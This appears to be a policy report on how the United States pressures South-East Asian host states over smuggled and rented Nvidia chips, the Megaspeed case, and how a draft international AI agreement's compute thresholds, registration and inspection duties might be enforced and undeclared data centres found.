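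Chinese companies rented advanced chips abroad on a large scale. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in South-East Asia. American law would have let these companies rent the same chips in the United States, but Tan thinks they preferred to rent abroad because the American government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

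The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that capacity rented abroad would make up about 24 per cent of China's computing by the end of the year. About three-quarters of that rented capacity was in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report.

A country earns little more than a broker's fee from smuggled chips, which only pass through it. Rented chips stay for years, and the data centres that house them bring investment and electricity sales. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. A government can therefore give up smuggling while losing little, but it could lose a good part of an industry if it gave up Chinese tenants.

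### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total from both the supply side and the demand side. For the supply-side estimate, it compiled indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege the diversion of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found between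 10 and 80 per cent of the total, with a median of 25 per cent. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch made its buyer-side estimate by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median result was about 700,000 chips. Epoch ran this calculation and the supply-side one many times with random values for the unknown quantities, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the supply side.

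The estimated total of smuggled chips depends most on the detection rate. If known cases accounted for 200,000 chips, a detection rate of 10 per cent would imply a total of 2 million, while a rate of 80 per cent would imply only 250,000. Epoch chose its central value for the rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The detection rate is also missing from the record of threats against host states.

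Two cases also make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch relied on the gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia could find, and its model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

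Averaging the two calculations narrows the range, which is reasonable only if their errors are independent. Both rely on some of the same press reports, so the real uncertainty is probably a little wider than Epoch's interval. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and by the newsletter ChinaTalk were fairly close to Epoch's. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch borrowed much of its method for the buyers' side.

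None of this shows whether pressure on host governments reduced smuggling. Epoch's median estimate of the computing power smuggled each year tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, when Singapore and Malaysia began to act. But in April 2025 Washington also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and buyers turned to smugglers.

### Megaspeed

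Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips across South-East Asia. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings cited in HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. The roughly 50,000 missing chips would be enough for five of the forbidden data centres in the opening example.

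The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. That same month, American officials and Singaporean police jointly inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments described these events in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 and disclosed no charges.

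Evidence that has come out since doesn't settle the matter. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found server racks with no chips, as Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. In late November Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre that Megaspeed had once described to investors as its largest. Nobody has confirmed that Megaspeed helped bring them in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China*, which relays the Bloomberg report. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, and it has hired a US law firm to count its chips.

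Some of the allegations concern renting instead. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor. The data centre's owner, YTL Power, denies this. If the report is right, the arrangement was probably lawful at the time and did not require any chips to leave Malaysia. An investigator who finds a Chinese company using restricted chips through Megaspeed therefore still has to establish where the chips were.

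On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six related or similar companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS will generally refuse the licences. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that BIS acted because of a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, so it did not have to prove that they had diverted anything. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reports that Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, Apex, calls Apex's listing "erroneous" and says it will challenge it.

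The US blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and only after a scandal about Nvidia's ties to the company and public complaints about the delay from lawmakers and the Treasury Secretary. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) also cites a Reuters report that the US had held off listing more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with China. Host governments could reasonably conclude that the US sometimes puts diplomacy ahead of its own controls, as it did with North Korea after the bombing of the Syrian reactor.

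### What Washington asked for, offered and threatened

The Biden administration's plan for host countries relied heavily on offering them access to more chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have divided the world into three groups. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, and countries under an American arms embargo could have bought almost none. Most others would have been limited to about 50,000 advanced chips each, though a government could have doubled its limit by agreeing with Washington on export controls and technology security. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the rule as part of working with foreign governments on "security and trust standards".

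The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the Diffusion Rule. According to Kharon, a research firm, BIS objected that the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS instead issued guidance to industry on preventing diversion (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). BIS never enforced the rule, so it provides no evidence on whether governments would tighten their controls in return for a larger quota.

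Washington later made similar deals one at a time in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided both met security and reporting requirements. Both companies have close ties to their governments. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The G42 case suggests that a buyer who wants American technology badly enough will give up Chinese suppliers, although the promises came from a company rather than a government and the reward was large.

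A year later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, made a licence mandatory for supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It covers renting chips to train a model for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

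BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which can be spread over several linked data centres, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would take five to six weeks to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would have about seven times the threshold performance.

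The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

The Commerce Department will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule and will consider consequences for them. It lists import restrictions, new chip licences and a lower status in the American export control system, as well as blacklisting and temporary export bans for the people and companies involved. This may be the first declaratory policy about computing to threaten host states. It is more specific than the Bush administration's "fully accountable" because it names the penalties. But the rule's summary does not define tolerating evasion, and a promise to "consider" consequences commits Washington to very little.

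Host governments also have some reason to wonder how long the rule will last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. A company could use that support to challenge the rule in court.

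That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat remote use of a chip as an export and let BIS penalise cloud companies that break the rules. The House of Representatives has passed versions of it twice, according to Tan, but the first stalled in the Senate and the revised one was still a proposal in November 2026. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Four chip security bills were awaiting a vote in mid-November, according to Okun and Viterale in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*. They expected further restrictions because of the scandal and the midterm elections, which strengthened critics of China in Congress.

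### What the host governments changed

Singapore has charged five people and six companies over suspicious server purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. It does not enforce other countries' export controls, but a buyer who lies to a supplier about where servers will end up can break Singapore's own law. In the newest case, from November 2026, prosecutors brought 41 charges against an executive of two companies that bought 917 servers. They allege that the companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to the supplier's crimes.

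This gives American controls some force in Singapore without Singapore having to adopt them. American law makes suppliers careful to ask who will use the chips, and Singapore can punish a false answer as it would any other deception. The method would not work against a company that told its supplier the truth and rented the chips to Alibaba.

It is unclear how much this American pressure achieved. Singapore began its investigation in February 2025 and calls it independent. Its home affairs ministry complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules*. Singapore also let American officials inspect Megaspeed 17 months before BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that the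 day after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was still investigating whether the company had broken local law.

Wong's reaction to the November rule shows that the chips used in Singapore matter more to the country than those sold on to other places. In 2025 Nvidia recorded 22 per cent of its chip revenue as sales to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Wong thought the country could manage a fall in the onward trade. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use, and offered to help American officials check on them, according to HeadTopics.

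Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country, though they can still import the chips without one. The trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix a permit, and customs officials are checking whether its chips left the country anyway, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia*, a Romanian report. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says there is no evidence that the chips left.

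American pressure probably contributed to the permit requirement. Ten days before Malaysia announced it, Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia was also trying to negotiate lower American tariffs, which gave it another reason to cooperate.

After the November 2026 listings, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data centres not to host the blacklisted companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The trade minister also told operators to comply with the new American rule. The ministry's advice is weaker than a law, but unlike the permit requirement, which applies only to chips leaving the country, it covers chips that stay in Malaysia.

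Indonesia raided Megaspeed's subsidiary and said it was reviewing the November rule. According to Ang, Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to be a transhipment hub and would examine companies, especially data centres, more closely. She made this promise the day after Washington announced the rule, and it is too early to tell what effect it has had.

These governments conceded most where it was easiest. They prosecuted deception, required permits for chip exports and let American officials inspect a suspect company. Pakistan behaved in much the same way in 2001, when it arrested al-Qaeda members but kept its links to the Taliban. However, Washington did not restrict renting until November 2026, so these governments may have left that business alone simply because it was also legal in America. The record so far is therefore little evidence of whether a threat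 could make a host give up computing that it profits from.

Going further may also bring trouble from Beijing. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies could be violating Chinese law if they implemented American restrictions on Huawei's chips. Okun and Viterale think companies in Singapore and Malaysia could be unable to obey one country's rules without breaking the other's. Tan adds that strict American conditions could push data centres towards Chinese chips, although Chinese suppliers currently have very few to export.

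### Penalties on companies and penalties on states

American prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Like the Entity List, these cases target people and companies. Measures that affect a whole country are newer, and the United States has threatened but not imposed the harshest of them.

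| American measure | Who bears the cost | In use by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges for smuggling | Individuals and companies | Yes |
| Entity List | Named companies | Yes |
| Licence for providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Suppliers and data centres anywhere | Yes, with 90 days' grace for existing services |
| Licence for sending chips to five countries | Buyers there without an American parent company | Yes |
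| Import restrictions or lower export control status for tolerating evasion | The host country as a whole | No, only threatened |

No public record shows Washington punishing a host state for tolerating evasion. The licence requirement for the five countries comes closest, but BIS bases it on the risk of diversion and does not accuse any of the governments of wrongdoing. A data centre company in Johor probably still sees it as a penalty for where it is based, because local companies have to apply for a licence to bring in chips and American rivals such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not.

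The rule covers Singapore and Malaysia even though both had helped Washington more than a year before it. This raises q, the chance that a host suffers despite having done what it reasonably could. Washington could reply that they had not done enough, since tens of thousands of chips appear to be missing. The harm would also be small if Washington granted licences generously to buyers in helpful countries.

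As summarized, the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list but sets no conditions for removing one. A government considering a tougher law or more inspectors therefore cannot tell what it would get in return. Singapore may be the first to find out, because on 17 November it agreed with Washington to work on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology.

Other governments will also notice that Japan is not on the list, although Tencent's deal there involved more than six times as many chips as INF Tech's in Indonesia. The omission makes sense if BIS considered only smuggling when it drew up the list. A Japanese data centre also still needs a licence to keep serving Tencent. But a government in South-East Asia might suspect that close allies get easier treatment, and reassess the threat with that in mind.

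The 90 days end on 17 February 2027. Data centres with large Chinese customers will then have to get a licence, drop those customers or break the American rule. Governments in the region will have to decide whether to help enforce the rule against companies that pay local taxes and were doing nothing illegal until a few months earlier.

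## Defining the offence when the same computers have lawful uses

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department threatened "countries that tolerate evasion". A trade minister in South-East Asia cannot tell from that phrase whether her government must act only against smugglers Washington has named or must also look for others.

Vagueness of this kind weakens a threat in two ways. A host that cannot tell where the line is may expect punishment for conduct it thought was allowed, which raises q, its risk of suffering despite complying. The threatening government can also decide that an awkward case falls short of the line, which lowers p, the host's risk if it shelters a site. But a precise line can leave out serious cases, as President Bush's 2006 warning to North Korea arguably did not cover the unfuelled reactor in Syria.

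An al-Qaeda training camp had no lawful use, so governments had little trouble saying what was wrong with it. A data centre, however, can use the same chips to process medical scans one day and train a forbidden model the next. The accuser therefore has to specify what the host must not allow. It could object to the possession of many chips, a failure to register them, a training run above a certain size, or a refusal to let inspectors in.

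The draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed in 2025 uses all four and attaches numbers to them, so it shows how each might work. Scher and colleagues describe many of its numbers as guesses and say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

### What the draft agreement would forbid

The draft sorts training runs by their total number of operations. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the host state must report the run in advance and give access to the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. Above 10^24, the draft bans training, with exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models, because developers have released many of these publicly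 and cannot recall them.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous, partly to allow for improvements in algorithms.

The draft also requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together on the same job. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on memory, because a limit on computing power alone can miss hardware spread over many small sites.

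These limits bind the host state as well as the developer. Under Article IV, a member may not "permit" anyone within its jurisdiction to do forbidden training, and Article V makes it responsible for getting every large enough group of chips into a declared facility. Article VIII forbids members to help with banned AI research, and it lists "hosting" as a form of help, along with funding, teaching and providing chips.

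The hosting clause deals with work divided between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each government could claim that the research was happening elsewhere, so the clause makes each responsible for its own part. The clause covers research rather than training as such, so an oversized training run that used only familiar methods would break Article IV instead.

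A host would find this clause the hardest to apply. The ban covers research into ways to train general-purpose AI with much less computing, but a technical body would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor, and could later change that division. A government can count chips, but it would struggle to judge whether a dozen programmers are improving a translation tool or discovering a way to train every kind of model with less computing.

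The draft is also unclear about how much a host must achieve. "Permit" suggests that the government knew of the training and could have acted. But under Article I each member "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders, and a government could breach that by failing to notice a run. A member that discovers a forbidden run must report and halt it, but the draft does not exempt members that do so from penalties. An exemption would lower q with little downside, provided it covered only governments that reported a run before anyone else had found it.

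### How quickly chips reach the limits

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its capacity performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A thousand of them therefore take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A developer with 100,000 chips can reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
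| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, such as 11.7 days for 1,000 H100s to reach 10^24 operations. They assume that the developer uses half of each chip's capacity and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer who switches to them reaches the limit sooner.

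The limit of 16 chips follows from this arithmetic. Sixteen chips would take five years to reach 10^24, or two years under the draft's assumptions, and few developers would wait that long. Limiting how many chips someone can possess therefore also limits training, and inspectors can check compliance by counting chips.

The company in the opening example, with 10,000 chips, would pass 10^24 operations in less than three days. The draft gives a host 24 hours, about a third of that time, to admit inspectors to a suspected site. An accuser who waits for evidence of forbidden training could easily arrive after the company has finished the model and copied it elsewhere.

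### The four offences

A limit on possession lets other governments object before anyone has trained anything, and the host cannot dispute the charge by arguing about what the chips were doing. On its own, though, the limit is far too broad, because cloud providers and many universities own more than 16 H100s and use them for things nobody wants to ban. The draft solves this for members by allowing larger groups of chips in monitored facilities. This does not help other states, because Article I lets only members own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country that never signed would be in the wrong simply for having an ordinary commercial data centre.

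Failure to register is a narrower offence, because the host can keep its data centres as long as it declares them. The draft gives members 120 days to submit a register of the location, type and number of their chips and how they are connected. They must then update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A minister can tell whether her government has filed a register, and filing one costs much less than closing a data centre, so even a modest penalty might make a host comply.

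A register does not show whether a declared site is being misused, and it is only as accurate and complete as the information chip owners provide. A government cannot declare a warehouse of chips it never noticed. It would be fairer to punish a government for failing to pass or enforce a registration law than for every missing entry.

The United States had its own reporting rule for about fifteen months under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the number format. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the regime as also covering large foreign jobs on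 American-owned cloud computers.

The company with 10,000 chips would have been well below the American threshold for clusters, but it is at 625 times the threshold in the draft agreement. The American order also placed the reporting duty on companies, which reported only to the US government. It gave other governments no basis for accusing a host.

A ban on training above a threshold comes closest to prohibiting what the accuser fears. A number also leaves less room for dispute than a word such as "dangerous". Scher and colleagues compare their limit to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, whereas nothing visible happens at a data centre when a training run passes 10^24 operations. The host would need to know what a tenant was computing, and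 for how long, to tell whether the tenant had exceeded the threshold.

Training thresholds also ignore the computing used after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it makes many attempts or works through more steps before it answers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that neither the American threshold nor the EU's, which is 10^25 and still in force, counts this computing. In his example, a developer could use extra computing after training to make a model from a 10^24 run perform like one from a 10^26 run. A host could therefore shelter a very capable system without breaching a training limit, though it would still have to register the chips. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing this later use and finds none adequate when a highly capable state runs the models itself.

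Refusing inspection is the one offence that a host cannot commit by accident. A government may not know about a warehouse, but it knows when it has turned an inspector away. It learns from the request what it must do, and it has a last chance to comply. A refusal also happens on a known date and in front of a witness, which helps the accuser persuade other governments that a breach occurred.

The offence of refusing an inspection applies only to hosts that somebody already suspects. Hosts can also have honest reasons to refuse, because a data centre may hold military secrets or patients' records, and a hostile neighbour might request inspections in order to spy. A host that stalls for a few days without refusing may also give the developer enough time to finish.

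| Offence | What it catches | What it misses | Can the host recognise it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possessing too many chips | The means to train, before anyone uses them | The difference between lawful and unlawful use | Yes, if it knows what is on its territory |
| Failing to register | Concealment, whatever the purpose | Misuse of declared sites | Yes, for sites it knows about |
| Training above a threshold | The forbidden act | Gains from better algorithms and from computing after training | Rarely, without monitoring the tenant |
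| Refusing inspection | Deliberate obstruction by the government | Sites that nobody suspects | Yes |

A threat would work best if it penalised governments for failing to keep a register and for refusing inspectors, because they control both. The limit on possession would then define which sites belong on the register. The training limit would still matter at declared sites, where monitors could check it, but it is a poor basis for accusing a government that could not see what its tenants were doing.

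### How better algorithms wear down a threshold

A threshold measures the computing that goes into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. Training methods and data keep improving, so developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability.

Suppose negotiators choose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because no model trained with less seems dangerous. If the computing needed for the same ability falls tenfold each year, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^23 FLOP after one year, and the draft would allow this with approval. After two years, the developer would need only 10^22 FLOP and would not have to tell anyone. Sixteen H100s, too few to need registering, could then train the model in 18 days.

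The draft assumes that the computing needed falls threefold each year. That figure comes from research summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the computing needed had halved about every eight months. Several later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the fall at about sixfold a year, or ninefold for the developers with the most efficient methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay giving its author's own view, offers a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate, but only for the fall in computing needed to match what others have already achieved.

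| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Time until 10^22 FLOP achieves what 10^24 did |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years |

These estimates are rough because few developers publish how much computing they used, and because tests of ability soon become too easy to be useful. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that published estimates differ by a factor of ten. In his model of whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips, this rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the answer, more than any other input.

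Very low thresholds may last longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the progress came from a few changes that help large runs much more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have cut the computing needed only twentyfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. But the draft's lower limit, 10^22 FLOP, is a million times higher. The Epoch AI essay calculates that, according to the same study, the computing needed falls about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP. Even at that rate, within six years a run of 10^22 FLOP could achieve what once took 10^24.

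Some of the progress also depends on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger, stronger one. An early example kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the computing. If an agreement stopped everyone from building larger models, progress from distillation might eventually end, but developers could still distil the large models that already exist.

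Without a ban, a fixed threshold can catch more models over time because developers are building larger ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A developer hiding in another country would instead try to reach a given ability with as few chips as possible.

The draft responds by banning research into more efficient training and by allowing the head of its technical body to lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. A lower threshold would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Lowering the thresholds keeps the limit useful but makes it harder for a host to follow. A training run that was lawful in January could be forbidden by June, and the host might not know. Hosts would need notice of each change and time to adapt. The duties to keep a register and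 admit inspectors are easier to follow because they stay the same when the thresholds change.

### Computing compared with other things that states have sheltered

Most of the evidence about deterring host states comes from threats over terrorists, nuclear material and ransomware. Computing resembles each of these in some ways, as well as laboratories that study dangerous germs.

| | Lawful value to the host | What outsiders can see | Speed of switching to unlawful use | Must harm come first? | Can the product leave as a file? |
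|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist training camp | None | Buildings and training grounds | No lawful use to switch from | No, though governments often wait for an attack | No |
| Fissile material | Electricity, medical isotopes | Large plants, though some stay hidden for years | Weeks at least | No, inspectors can measure quantities | No |
| Pathogen laboratory | Vaccines, diagnosis | Little that sets it apart from other laboratories | Days or weeks | No, but earlier evidence is scarce | Only the data |
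| Ransomware group | None, though it brings in money | Almost nothing until a victim receives a note | No lawful use to switch from | Usually | Yes |
| AI computing | Investment, exports, digital services | Large sites, partly from their power supply, but not their use | Minutes | No, the training itself harms nobody | Yes |

Several of these differences make computing harder to deter. An operator can switch from a forbidden run to a lawful job within minutes, so an inspector who finds the chips doing lawful work learns little about what they ran the night before. Converting a nuclear plant takes longer and may leave physical traces.

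A training run also has no victims. People who lose their files to ransomware know they have been attacked, but the case against a training run rests on a forecast of what the finished model might do. Other governments can disagree with that forecast in good faith, and those that do are unlikely to help punish the host.

The biggest problem is that the product is easy to move. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Israel ended Syria's reactor project by bombing one building, but closing a data centre achieves much less once the developer has copied the model out. The host can apologise and evict the developer, but the developer still has the model. A penalty at that stage serves mainly as a warning to other hosts.

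Other differences from the Taliban case make deterrence easier. A data centre with 10,000 chips cannot slip across a border as bin Laden did, even if its tenant can. The lawful value of computing gives the host a reason to resist, but it also gives sanctions an industry to threaten, and the Taliban had no comparable industry. Local companies with respectable customers might press their government to cooperate.

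The greatest advantage is that AI chips depend on a few suppliers. Belfield compares chips with the goods that nuclear exporters control because those goods have both civilian and military uses. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. A small group of governments could therefore cut off a host without persuading the rest of the world. A host that wants to maintain its industry also has to keep replacing its chips.

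This advantage takes time to work. A government that hopes to build a computing industry over a decade has good reason to fear losing its supply of chips, but the threat matters less to one that already has the chips and wants only a large payment or a finished model. Smuggling would also weaken the threat, as would alternative suppliers if China began exporting chips in large numbers.

### Who benefits from the line

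A government without advanced AI could object that these limits favour countries that are already ahead. The draft lets owners keep using models they trained before it took effect, including the dozens above 10^24, while a country without such a model could not build one. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, and together they could amend the agreement without anyone else's vote. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states and asks the others not to acquire nuclear weapons, has long drawn the same complaint.

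The objection matters for deterrence as well as justice. If voters in the host country see the rule as a way to hold them back, their government may gain support by refusing inspectors. Other countries that see it the same way will be reluctant to join sanctions, and some may offer the host help.

One answer is to trade access for monitoring. Belfield proposes an international agency that would spread the benefits of AI and check safeguards. Only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. The draft agreement would similarly approve most chip sales to members and let them keep running existing models under supervision. Both borrow from the nuclear treaty, under which inspectors monitor more than 700 facilities and countries may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Such a deal gives a host more to lose by sheltering a forbidden site. It also rewards a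 host for following the rules, which a threat alone does not.

The bargain looks fairer if the powerful countries accept the same limits. Under the draft, American and Chinese companies would also have to stop training above 10^24 FLOP. Under Belfield's plan, however, a project led by the United States and its allies would keep training the most advanced models. A country outside that group might reasonably ask why it should accept inspectors while the project continued.

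Hosts would also have to trust that the access will last. A government that had rewritten its laws to earn a larger chip quota under the Diffusion Rule would have received nothing, because the rule was abandoned. A fixed-term supply contract, signed before the inspectors arrive, would be a more convincing offer.

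## Finding an undeclared site

A government has little reason to keep an honest register of its AI computing if nobody can find what it leaves out. For a threat to work, investigators must find hidden sites often enough to make sheltering one risky, but rarely accuse a state that is not hiding any. In the earlier formula, this means raising p without raising q. Investigators must also work quickly, because ten thousand H100s can finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

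Investigators want to know whether a site exists, how large it is and what its operators compute there. The first is the easiest to establish and the last is by far the hardest. Unregistered chips break a registration rule whatever they are computing, so failure to register is much easier to prove than training above a threshold.

### Sales and shipping records

The first evidence of an undeclared site often appears before the site has electricity. Manufacturers know how many chips they sold, customs offices record where shipments went, and someone can count the chips that arrived. At Megaspeed, a comparison of this kind found about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Such a gap suggests hidden capacity and puts an upper limit on its size. It does not show where the chips are, whether they are in one place, or whether anyone has switched them on.

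*How to Catch a GPU* makes a similar comparison for the whole world. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 4.5 million have no clearly identified owner. About 1.1 million of those can be traced only to China in general, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. According to the paper, further work could identify many of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be larger than that, but this is a weak limit because a million chips would fill a hundred sites like the one in the opening example.

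### Power, cooling and satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large site needs both a big power supply and a lot of cooling. Ten thousand H100s draw 10 megawatts or a little more, day and night. Electricity companies can look for customers with this steady pattern, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have it too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. There are also several hundred ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts around the world, and possibly well over a thousand. Foreign investigators would usually need the host's electricity companies to share their records.

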